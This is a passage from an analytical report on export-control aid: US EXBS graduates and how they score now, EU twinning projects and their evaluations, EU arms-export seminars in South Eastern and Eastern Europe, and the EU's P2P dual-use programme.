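Graduation itself does not seem to have given these countries easier access to American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports, relaxed its rules for ten of the twelve in November 2005, but its *Revision of License Requirements and Licensing Policy* (2005) gives the reason as equal treatment for NATO members. The change covered Iceland, which is not on the list of graduates, and Slovakia, which had not yet graduated, but not Cyprus and Malta, which graduated alongside Slovakia.

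The change was largest for Bulgaria, Romania and the three Baltic states. Until then, American officials had reviewed sales of items controlled for national security reasons case by case, approving them if the item was for civilian use or would add little to the buyer's military strength. Under the new rule, they were to approve a sale unless there was a significant risk that the item would be diverted to a country still on the restricted list. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to reduce licence applications by about 56 a year across all the countries.

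Bulgaria, Latvia and Lithuania had already received "enhanced favorable consideration" as a reward for their efforts to protect exports and re-exports. Russia, Kazakhstan and Mongolia received it too, so the standard was probably not very high.

Membership of the supplier groups is another possible sign of success, though some countries joined too early for it to be a result of graduation. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, eight years before they left EXBS. Absence from a group is also weak evidence about a state's controls. Albright and colleagues record that Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia follow the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime without being members. These groups work by consensus, so one member can keep out a state that has good controls.

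A country can belong to these groups and still enforce controls poorly. Russia scores 78 out of 100 for international commitment in the same index, slightly above Cyprus, but minus 105 for enforcement. The groups have also become less reliable as a standard. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that international controls were under significant strain during 2025 and that states were increasingly acting alone or through other frameworks.

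### How the graduates score now

The Peddling Peril Index ranks 200 countries and territories on their controls over strategic trade. Albright and colleagues, at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, built the latest edition from 104 indicators, using information from 2022 and 2023. A country can earn up to 1,300 points, with 400 each for enforcement and for preventing proliferation financing (the funding of weapons programmes), 200 each for legislation and for the ability to detect strategic trade, and 100 for international commitment.

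| Country | Graduated (fiscal year) | Rank | Total points | Enforcement (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2006 | 6 | 1,037 | 364 |
| Czech Republic | 2004 | 7 | 1,029 | 325 |
| Estonia | 2006 | 16 | 1,010 | 339 |
| Malta | 2007 | 17 | 1,008 | 325 |
| Slovenia | 2006 | 22 | 994 | 334 |
| Lithuania | 2006 | 26 | 976 | 347 |
| Slovakia | 2007 | 27 | 968 | 341 |
| Hungary | 2004 | 30 | 937 | 328 |
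| Cyprus | 2007 | 31 | 934 | 299 |
| Romania | 2005 | 32 | 933 | 314 |
| Poland | 2004 | 42 | 842 | 298 |
| Bulgaria | 2005 | 45 | 824 | 266 |

The twelve countries average 958 points, compared with 579 for all 200 places in the index. The fourteen current EU members that joined before 2004 average slightly more, at 1,002. Latvia has the highest enforcement score of any country, just ahead of the United States and France.

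Poland and Bulgaria rank lowest of the twelve. Poland's low rank comes mostly from proliferation financing, where it scores only 102 points out of 400. That part of the index draws heavily on reviews of how countries combat money laundering, so it doesn't directly measure Polish export licensing. Bulgaria's weakness is closer to the work EXBS did, since it has the lowest scores of the twelve for both legislation and enforcement. Bulgaria finishes only eight points ahead of Serbia and fourteen ahead of Moldova, neither of which graduated with it.

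The five countries that graduated by 2005 now average 913 points, and the seven that graduated later average 990. If the department was graduating the strongest systems first, their lead has not lasted. Laws, governments and budgets have changed in the nearly two decades between the two measurements, so this is weak evidence that anyone made a mistake in 2004.

A more useful comparison is with countries that had American help but did not join the EU. In 2004 the White House credited EXBS with substantial progress in the Balkans and nine named countries. Two of the nine, Cyprus and Malta, joined the EU that year and now average 971 points. The other seven (Azerbaijan, Jordan, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova, Thailand, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates) average 742.

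This suggests that membership, or the EU aid and law that came with it, made a large difference. But the two groups also differ in other ways. Several of the seven are much poorer than Cyprus or Malta, and Ukraine was at war when the researchers gathered their data. Countries can also reach a respectable score without membership. The United Arab Emirates, which is rich, has 898 points and no prospect of joining. Kazakhstan, another EXBS recipient outside the EU, ties with Poland on 842 and beats it on enforcement.

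The index focuses on nuclear-related trade. Its first edition came out in 2017, so it can't be used to measure how much any of the twelve improved while EXBS was helping them. Countries also score higher for having comprehensive laws, which EU members largely get from the EU. Eleven of the twelve score at least 189 out of 200 for legislation, but these scores are very little evidence of what their own officials do.

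Albright and colleagues relied mainly on public documents, supplemented by expert interviews covering more than 60 countries, and did not send staff to inspect national systems. Many of the experts had provided capacity-building assistance or worked on programmes that did. They probably knew the licensing offices better than anyone else the team could have interviewed, but some may have been assessing countries they had helped. Albright and colleagues warn that a high score does not mean a country's controls are adequate.

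### The grinder in Riga

The jig grinder case shows two graduates at work. Latvian officials, together with American investigators, stopped the machine in Riga. The scheme had begun in 2018, twelve years after Latvia left the programme. EXBS was meant to produce this kind of enforcement, and the seizure is consistent with Latvia's high score, though one seizure cannot show how many other machines got through.

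But Latvia's good standing had also helped the smugglers, who named a Latvian buyer to avoid the American licence requirement. Albright and colleagues see a wider problem since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, with smugglers now exploiting countries with well-developed controls as well as those with poor ones. They also consider prosecution too weak in many EU countries.

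## EU twinning: officials lent to candidate administrations

Under twinning, the EU lends candidate states officials who still work for a member state, and that state will later vote on whether the candidate can join. Most of the advisers the US Customs Service stationed abroad, by contrast, had retired from government.

The European Commission launched twinning in May 1998 to help candidates apply the acquis, the body of EU law they must adopt. Until then it had bought advice mainly from private firms. The EU funded 503 projects between 1998 and 2001, with about 300 running at any one time, according to the Commission's *Second Generation Twinning* (2004), an evaluation by an outside consortium. The early projects were in the ten central and eastern European candidates, all of which graduated from EXBS.

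### From request to final report

A twinning project starts when a ministry in the candidate state identifies something it cannot yet do and writes a short project description, with the Commission's help and within the Commission's priorities (Pot, Blomeyer and colleagues, 2011, *Review of Twinning in Turkey*). This stage takes around nine months, according to Cooper and Johansen (2003) in *An Evaluation of Completed Twinning Projects*.

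The Commission sends the project description to the member states, and any administration that wants the work submits a proposal. The candidate hears the presentations and picks a partner. In the early years candidates wanted more help than member states could supply, and a ministry with good contacts abroad had an advantage. Slovenian ministries regularly approached suitable administrations in advance.

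The two sides then write a contract with a budget, a timetable and a list of results. Early contracts used the term "guaranteed results" and later ones "mandatory results". A typical result is a new unit, a working computer system or a group of trained staff, which should be in place when the project ends. The contract also lists what the candidate's government must do itself, such as passing a law. The Commission's delegation in the country would not approve a contract until the government had made those commitments.

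Twinning projects were often slow to start. The European Court of Auditors (2003), the EU's external auditor, found in a special report on twinning that 30 per cent of the projects in the 2000 selection round had still not started in February 2002. The European Commission's 2004 evaluation reprints the report's conclusions.

Once the contract is in force, the member state sends a resident adviser to work full time in the candidate's ministry for up to two years, alongside a local counterpart. Short-term experts visit to teach particular subjects. A project leader in the adviser's home administration directs the work, and the partners report every quarter on whether they have met their benchmarks. The project closes with a final report.

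Payment did not depend on achieving the results, and the auditors recommended dropping the word "guarantee" because it was misleading.

In the early 2000s the average twinning project lasted 18 months and cost about €1 million. A smaller version called twinning light had no resident adviser and a limit of €150,000, but candidates made little use of it at first because the paperwork took almost as long as for a full project. The EU also offered single expert visits and workshops through TAIEX for still smaller needs.

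### Officials or consultants

Under twinning, a ministry shares responsibility for the result, whereas it can hold hired consultants responsible for theirs. It has to supply staff, make decisions and change its own procedures. Cooper and Johansen found that this shocked many candidates, who were used to treating outside help as "something we can leave to the consultants". Some also resented the Commission for imposing twinning with little explanation, and some advisers had to overcome suspicion that they were the Commission's "spies".

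The main argument for using officials is that few other people know the work. A consultant can copy the EU's control list into national law, but people mostly learn to judge whether a Latvian welding company really needs a jig grinder by working in a licensing office. The European Commission's 2004 evaluators thought private firms could not have supplied enough expertise in EU law to meet the demand, except on regional development funds, because the member states themselves relied heavily on consultants in that field.

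They advised considering consultants for narrow tasks that need a precise skill, and twinning for complex tasks that involve several ministries. By that standard, a licensing office could buy its software from a firm, but it would use twinning to get the trade ministry, the customs service and the intelligence service to consult one another about a suspicious buyer.

The evidence that twinning gets better results than consultants is thinner. The 2004 evaluators rated projects, many of which also depended on separate equipment contracts, and warned that they had not assessed either method itself. Their colleagues in the Czech Republic did report that ministries were more involved in designing and running twinning projects than consultancy projects, and used the results more afterwards. But, as the Court of Auditors complained, the Commission often chose twinning by default, so the two methods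 were probably not considered on equal terms for the same kinds of task. Cooper and Johansen called the whole argument "doctrinaire and sterile" and wanted the Commission to decide case by case.

### A French adviser in the Czech customs service

One project that the 2004 evaluators cited as good practice paired the Czech customs directorate with a French team. The French had relevant experience because they had moved some responsibilities from their tax administration to their customs administration in 1993.

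The work covered excise duties, the training of 140 to 150 trainers, and new procedures for computer systems compatible with the EU's. A resident adviser worked in the directorate and brought in 27 short-term experts. The contract set clear benchmarks and dates. The project was due to end in May 2004, the month the Czech Republic joined the EU and its customs officers began guarding the EU's common market.

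The evaluators gave several reasons why the project was going well. The directorate already had its own strategic plan and knew what membership would change. It had assigned enough staff to absorb the training, and the adviser's counterpart had the authority to make decisions. The Czech team also spoke French. Most of these advantages existed before the adviser arrived, so a weaker customs service might have achieved much less with the same French team.

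The evaluators published their account in March 2004, two months before the project was due to end. It is good evidence of how a well-run project works, but it cannot show whether the trainers were still teaching in 2006.

Hungary's border management project had a more mixed outlook. The evaluators expected border management to meet EU requirements by accession, but they expected some improvement in its staffing strategy only if the interior ministry and the other institutions involved showed commitment to change and accepted the experts' terms. A detailed analysis of jobs was among the things still missing, and the experts could request it but the Hungarian side had to prepare it.

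### Results when projects closed

Cooper and Johansen's title describes an evaluation of completed projects, but they explain in their introduction that they did not examine even a small sample of them. They were officials from the British and Danish schools of public administration, and they worked quickly from existing reports, interviews and a questionnaire. They wrote for the national officials who coordinate twinning. They mostly consulted people who ran twinning, so it is not very surprising that everyone they consulted thought it had made a valuable contribution.

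Cooper and Johansen report that people involved in the first twinning projects, from 1998 and 1999, commonly said about 25 per cent had achieved their guaranteed results. They warn that such estimates are neither accurate nor consistent. They blame the failures on vague and overambitious plans, and describe projects that missed benchmark after benchmark until everybody quietly accepted that the results would not be achieved.

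The Court of Auditors reached a similar conclusion by analysing completed projects, so its finding is stronger evidence than the informal estimate. Projects had generally fallen short of their objectives, and partners had often delivered only part of the guaranteed results by the time a project ended. The auditors thought it unrealistic to expect a single 18-month project to produce a fully working organisation. They also found more progress in passing EU laws than in applying and enforcing them.

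For the 2004 evaluation, local evaluators rated 86 projects from the 1999 to 2002 programmes on five criteria. The table gives the combined figures for 1999 to 2001 and leaves out projects that the evaluators considered too new to rate.

| Criterion | What the evaluators judged | Satisfactory or better | Unsatisfactory or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the project matched the priorities for accession | 91% | 9% |
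| Efficiency | How well the partners turned money and time into results | 58% | 42% |
| Effectiveness | Whether the project met, or would meet, its objectives | 59% | 41% |
| Impact | Whether it had, or would have, wider effects | 62% | 38% |
| Sustainability | Whether the results were likely to last | 55% | 45% |

The evaluators called twinning's overall performance satisfactory because about two-thirds of all ratings were positive. Ratings for relevance raised that share considerably, and projects could easily do well on relevance because the Commission had already limited them to its own priorities. Among ratings for the other criteria, 42 per cent were negative.

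The evaluators also saw a clear improvement over time, which the numbers only partly support. Efficiency rose each year, but 63 per cent of the rated projects from 1999 were effective, compared with 51 per cent from 2000 and 59 per cent from 2001. The 1999 projects had finished or nearly finished when the evaluators saw them, and the evaluators found that projects tend to look better near the end. That may explain the dip, but it makes it hard to tell whether later projects were better.

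Turkey used twinning from 2002. Pot and colleagues count 91 projects there up to 2008, worth €119.3 million. Thirty of them were in justice and home affairs, which includes border control. Pot and colleagues collected existing ratings and converted them to a seven-point scale on which 1 means "moderately satisfactory". The average was 0.90 for effectiveness and 0.28 for efficiency. Each rating covered a whole programme, which might include an equipment contract as well as the twinning project, so the scores are at best a rough guide to the twinning itself.

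The 2004 evaluation found that projects in justice and home affairs were among the most effective. The evaluators thought twinning suited this field because EU rules spell out what border services must do. That was equally true in Turkey, yet projects in this field achieved slightly less than the average project there, although they ran more efficiently. This may be because most of the earlier candidates were about to join the EU, while Turkey had no entry date.

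The case studies that Pot and colleagues selected suggest that a government may also welcome help in controlling its borders more than help in controlling its police. The eight successful projects include a border police training system and the second stage of a customs modernisation programme. The eight less successful ones include an independent police complaints commission and training for the gendarmerie in European rights standards. Sixteen hand-picked cases are too few to establish that governments have this preference.

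The broadest review is the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Twinning instrument in the period 2010-2017* (2019), which another outside consortium carried out between February 2018 and February 2019. It covers 527 projects in 20 countries, worth €556.1 million. Slightly more than half were in enlargement countries, and the rest were in neighbouring states to the EU's south and east, such as Tunisia and Azerbaijan. Croatia, which joined the EU in 2013, had the most projects, with 69. The evaluators examined several fields closely, including taxation, external audit and anti-corruption work, and concluded that most of the projects they reviewed appeared to have achieved their mandatory results.

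That is a much better record than 25 per cent, but part of the improvement probably comes from smaller promises. Cooper and Johansen had already noticed that projects from 2000 and 2001 had narrower, more reasonable aims. A ministry that promises to train 20 inspectors will succeed more often than one that promises to reform the inspectorate. Promising less was sensible, but it means we cannot directly compare the two periods' success rates.

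### What remained after the adviser left

The sustainability ratings from 2004 are forecasts. The evaluators saw most projects while they were still running, so they could not know whether a ministry would keep paying for a new unit after the adviser left. They admitted that for projects at an early stage, they tended to guess sustainability from how efficiently the work was going.

Justice and home affairs projects appear to have the widest gap between achieving results and sustaining them. Evaluators rated 83 per cent of these projects effective but only 53 per cent sustainable. The percentages would be consistent with a group of 17 projects, which would make the difference five projects, and some of the rest may not have been rated. Even so, a border service can evidently meet every benchmark in its contract and still leave an evaluator doubtful that it will be doing the work in a few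 years.

The forecasts may also have been too pessimistic. Several evaluators told the 2004 team that a project's benefits became easier to see once officials had had time to absorb the ideas. When the consortium reviewed its findings in November 2003, its evaluators were generally more positive than in their original reports. Slovenia's first project on the EU's regional funds was only a partial success when it ended in April 2001, partly because even the Commission had not yet decided what it required. Local evaluators later thought the training had improved Slovenian policy and helped subsequent projects.

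Most of the lasting benefit of a twinning project is what officials learn, and a ministry loses that knowledge when they leave. Training local trainers partly reduces this risk because they can teach new recruits, and the Czech customs project invested heavily in it. Before its German advisers arrived, the Czech audit office hired extra staff and chose both new and long-serving employees for the project, so that it would not lose all the knowledge if one group left.

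The 2004 evaluators found that in many cases nobody formally checked whether trainees had acquired the skills, though a Slovenian project on police cooperation did award full accreditation. The ratings do not record how many trained officials were still in their jobs a year later. Turnover is a plausible reason for results to fade, but these evaluations do not measure how much it mattered.

Sometimes officials had never learned the work because an adviser, under pressure to deliver a result on time, had done it for them. In a Romanian environmental project, the adviser was calculating what it would cost the country to apply EU law, figures the ministry had to give the Commission by October 2003. The evaluator feared that the Romanian staff would not learn to do the calculation themselves. Evaluators in Bulgaria reported more generally that foreign partners did much of the work and the ministry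 contributed little. The contract encourages this, because the adviser's calculation counts towards the result even if no one in the ministry could repeat it.

Evaluators most often blamed disappointing results on the candidate's failure to provide enough staff, and they disagreed about why this happened. Some ministries had underestimated the work, but at least one evaluator thought that a ministry which supplied no staff did not care about the project. Missing staff could support either side of the long-running debate over whether candidates lack capacity or incentives.

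The 2004 evaluators found a stated political commitment in all 30 projects they checked, but it did not always survive a change of minister and may sometimes have meant little. In Bulgaria, a project to modernise the tax administration had carried out many activities without any concrete effect. Its evaluator doubted that it would achieve much, partly because the government lacked commitment.

Even a committed minister could not always protect the results. Cooper and Johansen saw weaknesses across the whole civil service as the greatest single obstacle, and suggested that specific projects, such as pay reform, might help. The 2004 evaluators agreed that without wider reform, twinning risked building elaborate structures on "very shaky foundations". For example, a customs service can't easily keep its best analysts if every ministry is losing staff to private firms.

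In 2003 the Court of Auditors recommended that every contract require an evaluation, after the project ended, of whether its results had lasted. Cooper and Johansen suggested waiting at least six months after the adviser left before doing a full evaluation. In 2019 the European Commission's evaluators still found that nobody was following up completed projects properly. They described evidence of long-term impact as "more elusive" than evidence of results, but added that this did not mean there had been no impact.

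### Helpers with a vote

A candidate can join the EU only if every member state agrees. A government whose officials have spent two years rebuilding a candidate's customs service has some reason to think well of it, and might be embarrassed to declare it unfit. This is a weaker form of the self-review threat than in the earlier example of the official sent back to rate her own work, because the ministers who vote did not draft the procedures and may never have heard of the project.

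A member state that helps a candidate may also have good reasons to be strict. Austria, Germany and Italy took part in border-control projects in Slovenia, Hungary and Slovakia, and the 2004 evaluators thought that member states next to the candidates were especially keen to see EU law properly applied there. If a new member's border guards let smugglers through, its neighbours are likely to suffer first. A neighbour that helps with border control therefore has an interest in making the border secure as well as in making its own project look successful.

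The adviser's access creates another difficulty. A good adviser learns which files are missing and which managers are incompetent, and the ministry cannot be sure that this information will stay confidential. The officials who suspected their advisers of spying thought it was for the Commission, but they could have had the same worry about the adviser's own government. If officials hide their worst problems, the adviser cannot help with them, so the vote can make the help less useful even if it never affects the judgement.

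Candidates also choose their twinning partners, and one that needs a particular government's support might prefer its officials to better qualified ones from elsewhere. The reasons that evaluators recorded were practical. Slovenia worked with Austria on chemicals because the two countries had regulators of similar size, and with Germany and Sweden on social security because Germany had a similar system and Sweden had recently adopted the same EU rules. However, a ministry would be unlikely to tell an evaluator that it had chosen a partner to win that country's vote.

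By the late 2010s, many candidates had less choice of twinning partner. The 2019 evaluation found that more and more projects attracted only one bid or none, partly because budget cuts had left member states reluctant to lose key staff for several years. A candidate with only one bid couldn't choose between a member state likely to vote in its favour and one that would train its officials well.

These evaluations provide no evidence that twinning biased a member state's judgement of a candidate. But neither team set out to study whether governments judged the candidates they had helped more favourably, so the lack of evidence does not show that the judgements were fair. The 2004 team asked which tasks suited twinning and what made projects succeed, and the 2019 team asked about twinning's rules, its added value and its contribution to reform in three fields.

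Final accession votes would reveal little about whether governments treat candidates they have helped differently. Accession requires unanimity, so every government has voted yes to every country that has joined. A better test would compare how governments treated candidates they had helped with how they treated others during the years of negotiation, when a single member state can hold up progress.

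The timing of the 2004 enlargement also makes it unlikely that individual projects influenced the decision. EU leaders agreed to admit the ten new members in December 2002 and signed the treaty in April 2003, when hundreds of twinning projects were still running. The French team in the Czech customs service had another year to go, so the project's final report could not have influenced the French government's vote.

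Turkey is the clearest sign that member states do not reliably support the candidates they help. Germany took part in 36 of the 91 projects there and led 29 of them, far more than any other member state. Yet Angela Merkel, who became German chancellor in November 2005, openly preferred a "privileged partnership" with Turkey to full membership. This shows her government's general position on Turkey, but not whether German officials were too generous to the ministries they had advised.

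The EU's unanimity rule protects it against one lenient helper, because any other government can still refuse to admit the candidate. This protection is weaker when almost every government is a helper, and 24 member states supplied officials between 2010 and 2017. But each of them usually knew only a few offices in any one candidate state. The French government, for example, had a stake in how people judged Czech customs, but much less in how they judged the Czech audit office, whose advisers were German.

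## EU export-control aid in South Eastern and Eastern Europe

The EU has also trained officials from countries it had no plans to admit. From 2008 it paid for similar seminars on arms exports in South Eastern Europe, which had a clear prospect of membership, and in Eastern Europe, which did not. Holtom and Mićić chose these regions for their 2012 study because of that contrast. The twelve countries that graduated from EXBS don't allow such a comparison, because all of them were joining the EU.

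The South Eastern group consisted of Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Montenegro, Serbia and the country now called North Macedonia. The EU recognised all six as candidates or potential candidates. The Eastern group consisted of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. None of these had applied to join, although politicians in Georgia and Ukraine had said they wanted their countries to.

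The seminars dealt with conventional weapons. EU governments adopted a Code of Conduct on arms exports in 1998 and replaced it with a legally binding Common Position in 2008. Both contain criteria that officials apply to each proposed sale, such as whether the buyer is under an arms embargo or might use the weapons for internal repression. A government outside the EU can align with these rules by formally declaring that it accepts the criteria. The EU wanted its neighbours to do so partly for security and partly because European arms manufacturers wanted their competitors to face the same restrictions.

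### What the seminars offered

The EU set aside €500,500 for a first round of seminars in 2008 and €787,000 for a second round, which it approved in December 2009. Some of the money went to North Africa. Turkey turned down its seminar, saying it did not need help. Over the two rounds, the EU allocated about €293,000 to seminars for South Eastern Europe and about €355,000 to seminars for Eastern Europe, including one for Ukraine alone. Eastern Europe got slightly more seminar money despite its weaker prospects of joining the EU, but the second budget also included €328,000 for study visits open only to official candidates.

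Each seminar lasted two days. Officials from member states explained how they interpreted the criteria and how they regulated brokers (dealers who arrange arms sales between other parties) and goods in transit. Participants described their own systems and discussed how to work with industry.

The South Eastern seminars added a half-day workshop for licensing officers. Member states wrote cases based on real applications for the participants to discuss, and Croatia and Serbia presented difficult cases of their own at a seminar in Tirana in June 2009. The officers also talked about where to find information on a buyer and about the political and economic pressure to approve a sale.

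The study visits were disappointing. The EU had planned exchanges of up to a month, but member states could not spare licensing officers for that long, so the exchanges were cut to one-week visits. Officials from Croatia, Montenegro and North Macedonia went to Hungary, Portugal, Poland and the Czech Republic in 2011 and early 2012. They met a wider range of agencies than they would have at home, but Holtom and Mićić thought the visits were otherwise much like the seminars.

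Holtom and Mićić doubted that two days of seminars a year could do much to help a country write and apply an arms-export law. Of the seminars' five official goals, they saw the most progress on training licensing officers, who had met foreign colleagues they could now ask about a doubtful buyer. This is plausible, but Holtom and Mićić did not examine licensing decisions, so they could not tell whether the officers had become better at refusing bad sales.

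### Which states aligned, and when

By 2012, four of the six South Eastern states had formally aligned with the EU's rules. The other two, Albania and Serbia, had only referred to the EU criteria in national decrees. None of the six Eastern states had aligned. Holtom and Mićić concluded that the prospect of membership correlated strongly with alignment, or at least with a reference to the criteria in national law.

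The seminars probably did not cause these alignments. Croatia aligned with the Code in May 2002, Bosnia and North Macedonia in 2005, and Montenegro in 2007, while the first seminar under the 2008 budget took place in May 2008. All four later aligned with the Common Position too, but they had already accepted its predecessor, the Code. Albania and Serbia were the only South Eastern states the seminars could still have persuaded, and neither had formally aligned after four regional seminars. So the seminars seem to have had almost no effect on formal alignment in either region.

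The EU's earlier efforts might have had more influence. In November 2004 it began writing to governments in both regions to explain the Code and ask whether they were interested in applying it. Moldova and Ukraine replied but did not align with the Code, while Bosnia aligned in 2005 even though it had not replied by the end of that year.

Holtom and Mićić warn that it is difficult to attribute any change to the seminars, because other donors were working in the same countries, the EU was giving separate aid on dual-use goods, and domestic politics probably played a part. Both researchers worked at SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that had organised the first such seminars in 2005, and Mićić had designed training for the region. If these ties biased them, it should have been in the seminars' favour, so their finding that the Eastern seminars had achieved little is more credible.

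The countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007 had also aligned quickly with the Code, years before becoming members. The EU offered the candidates help with drafting laws and training officials in 2003, only a year before ten of them joined. According to Holtom and Mićić, the main lesson of the 2004 enlargement was that this preparation had been insufficient. Governments had evidently declared that they accepted the criteria long before their officials were ready to apply them.

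Preparation was just as limited for dual-use goods. Ivana Gengler-Mićić, in a chapter of Michel and Lehofer's *Incentives of Europe for Non-Proliferation Outreach Activities*, recalls that the EU had no dedicated programme to help the 2004 entrants control their export. A few member states helped individual candidates, and the United States provided much of the remaining help.

### Differences between the two regions

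The two regions differed in the seminars they received as well as in their prospects of joining the EU, so the contrast in their alignment is not strong evidence that membership mattered. The Eastern seminars consisted mostly of general discussion until November 2011, when the organisers introduced case studies and found that they worked well.

The South Eastern seminars also covered how EU governments tell one another about licences they have refused, and a Norwegian official explained how Norway took part in the exchange. Knowing about these refusals is valuable to a small licensing office because a buyer refused by one country often tries another. The organisers left the subject out of the Eastern seminars because no Eastern state had aligned. The omission gave those states less reason to align, and Holtom and Mićić complain that nobody clearly explained the benefits of alignment to them.

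Some Eastern states also had more to lose from alignment. Belarus's arms industry still earned money from exports, while Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova produced few arms for export but had surplus weapons they could sell. The Eastern states also depended to varying degrees on the Russian arms industry, which limited their freedom to set their own policy. Such governments might have declined to align even if the EU had offered them membership.

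Politics also hindered the training. Azerbaijan refused to participate actively in a seminar that Armenia also attended, and did not present its export-control system until 2011. Belarus missed the first Eastern seminar but attended the third, although it was by then under an EU arms embargo.

The Eastern states therefore had less to gain from aligning, in some cases had more to lose, and received less practical training. Each of these factors would make alignment less likely, but six states in each region are too few to tell how much each factor mattered.

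### The list of aligned states in 2026

Croatia joined the EU in 2013, and Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine have since become candidates. The Council of the European Union's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) on arms exports, adopted in April, lists eight aligned countries outside the EU. Five are in South Eastern or Eastern Europe, and the others are Canada, Iceland and Norway.

| Country | Aligned with the Code | On the 2026 list | Position in the EU process |
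|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | No | Yes | Candidate since 2014 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 2005 | Yes | Candidate since 2022 |
| Croatia | 2002 | Bound as a member | Member since 2013 |
| Montenegro | 2007 | Yes | Candidate since 2010 |
| North Macedonia | 2005 | Yes | Candidate since 2005 |
| Serbia | No | No | Candidate since 2012 |
| Georgia | No | Yes | Candidate since 2023 |
| Moldova | No | No | Candidate since 2022 |
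| Ukraine | No | No | Candidate since 2022 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus | No | No | Not candidates |

The correlation has partly held up. All five aligned states in the table are candidates, and none of the three states without candidate status has aligned. But candidate status is clearly not enough to make a government align. Serbia has been a candidate for 14 years and is still not on the list, and neither are Moldova and Ukraine, which are also candidates.

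Official candidate status also matters less than the simple correlation suggests. Bosnia aligned 17 years before it became a candidate, and Croatia aligned nine months before it applied to join. If the EU's offer influenced them, it did so while membership was still distant.

Georgia may be the best example of aid having an effect. In 2012 BAFA, the German export-control agency that then ran the EU's seminars, was helping Georgia draft a new law, and Georgian officials had responded well to the idea of including the EU's criteria. The Council's list gives no dates, so it does not show whether Georgia aligned before or after it became a candidate in December 2023. If it aligned before, the drafting help probably mattered more than the offer of membership, though Georgian politicians already hoped to join.

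Canada and Norway aligned without seeking membership, but aligning required little of them because their export controls were already similar to the EU's. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned against counting such easy compliance as a success.

Alignment by itself still brings few benefits. At a seminar in Montenegro in April 2011, the EU and the South Eastern states announced that they would cooperate more closely on sharing information about refused licences. Fifteen years later, the Council mentions an information exchange system with only one aligned country, Norway. A Balkan government that aligns mainly gains better relations with the EU, which matter much more if it hopes to join.

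### The Partner-to-Partner programme

The EU runs a separate programme for dual-use goods because the European Commission handles trade in them, while the member states' governments kept arms exports under their joint foreign policy. The programme took the name Partner-to-Partner (P2P) in 2016. According to its website, EU P2P, it began in 2004 with four members in South Eastern Europe, but other accounts say it began in 2005 with three countries. The dates probably differ because SIPRI began the work in 2005 with money from a 2004 pilot project, and the number of countries probably differs because Serbia and Montenegro were one country until 2006.

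P2P grew from 18 partner countries in its 2008 to 2010 phase to 28 in the next, and it now has more than 30 partners in 12 regions. About 200 experts are available to teach or advise on its projects.

The work begins with an analysis of what a country's controls lack and a "roadmap" agreed with its government. Lawyers comment on draft legislation, licensing officers work through case studies, and customs officers learn to identify controlled goods. P2P also trains local instructors and helps governments find out which of their companies trade in dual-use items. Its methods are similar to those of the US programme, and for years both divided their work into five similar areas. The two lists did not quite match, however, so ministries receiving help from both had to work with two sets of categories. The EU's approach changed again in 2015, when a French-led consortium took over most of the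 work.

The EU spends far less on this aid than the United States. Andrea Viski, in Michel and Lehofer's volume, compares an EXBS budget of $58.7 million for 2016 alone with about €7 million for the EU's dual-use projects over two or three years. The comparison is not entirely fair, since EXBS also buys equipment and works on border security, but the difference affects what the EU can do. The United States had around 20 advisers living abroad, covering 40 countries, while the EU had posted long-term experts to only a few places, including Jordan and Kazakhstan.

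P2P's main global project has even less money for each country. According to the EU Global Threats programme, it has €6 million for December 2023 to December 2026 and covers 51 listed locations, from Albania to Zambia. Split equally, that is about €38,000 a year for each location. An early twinning project, by comparison, cost about €1 million. P2P can pay for a few workshops and some legal advice, but it can't rebuild each country's licensing office.

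P2P reports that more than 17 countries have formally adopted some version of the EU's dual-use control list. Officials in these countries can then refer to the same machine by the same code. In Jordan and Kazakhstan, one of the programme's main achievements was to have the EU regulation and its list translated into Arabic and Russian. But some of the adopted versions may be several years out of date, and adopting a list has no effect unless somebody checks shipments against it.

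The number also partly reflects how the EU picks its partners. Lia Caponetti of the University of Liège explains in *Looking for the correlation*, a chapter in Michel and Lehofer's volume, that the EU considers a country's importance to European security and trade, its industry, its links to other EU programmes and its government's willingness to cooperate. Cooperative governments are more likely to adopt the list anyway, so some of the 17 might have done so without the programme.

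### Croatia before it joined

Croatia took part in the programme from the first pilot project until it joined the EU in July 2013. According to Gengler-Mićić, no other member state had received dedicated EU aid for dual-use export controls before joining. When Croatia was amending its dual-use law in 2008, the EU was negotiating a new regulation. The legal advisers the EU sent knew what was being discussed in Brussels, so Croatian officials could include the likely changes. Croatia passed the law a year before the EU adopted its regulation, and the two were consistent.

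Knowing the likely changes would have been much less useful to a country that did not expect to join the EU, so the aid and the prospect of membership reinforced each other. Croatia was also a promising recipient because it probably already had reasonable controls, having joined the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2005, the year the EU's project started. It was receiving American aid too, and still qualified for it in 2017, even as it attended meetings for countries that had graduated.

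Gengler-Mićić gives most of the credit to a small group of Croatian officials who stayed in their jobs for years. They made sure that seminars from different donors built on one another, and later taught officials elsewhere in the Balkans and in Thailand and Brunei. She warns that if these officials retired or moved on, the system would survive but might develop differently or more slowly. She relied on help from Croatian officials, so her account may be somewhat flattering to them. It also gives no figures for licences refused or shipments stopped.

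### Moldova's law and its enforcement

Moldova is a harder test than Croatia because it received EU aid for years before it had a realistic prospect of joining. The EU included it in the Eastern seminars on arms exports from 2009, and it was a dual-use partner by 2017. Its association agreement, which came into force in July 2016, contains a clause on weapons of mass destruction. Caponetti finds that the wording of these clauses hardly varies between agreements. The clause in Georgia's agreement, which Caponetti quotes, commits the parties to an effective system of national export controls, covering transit as well as exports, with checks on how buyers will use dual-use technology and effective penalties for breaches.

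Moldova accepted a duty to control dual-use exports six years before it became a candidate. The EU Global Threats programme lists an update of Moldova's dual-use trade law among the achievements of the project that began in December 2023. Candidate status may have given the government a stronger reason to act, or the project's lawyers may have helped, and the timing fits both explanations equally well. Moldova already had a law to update, so some of the progress must have come earlier.

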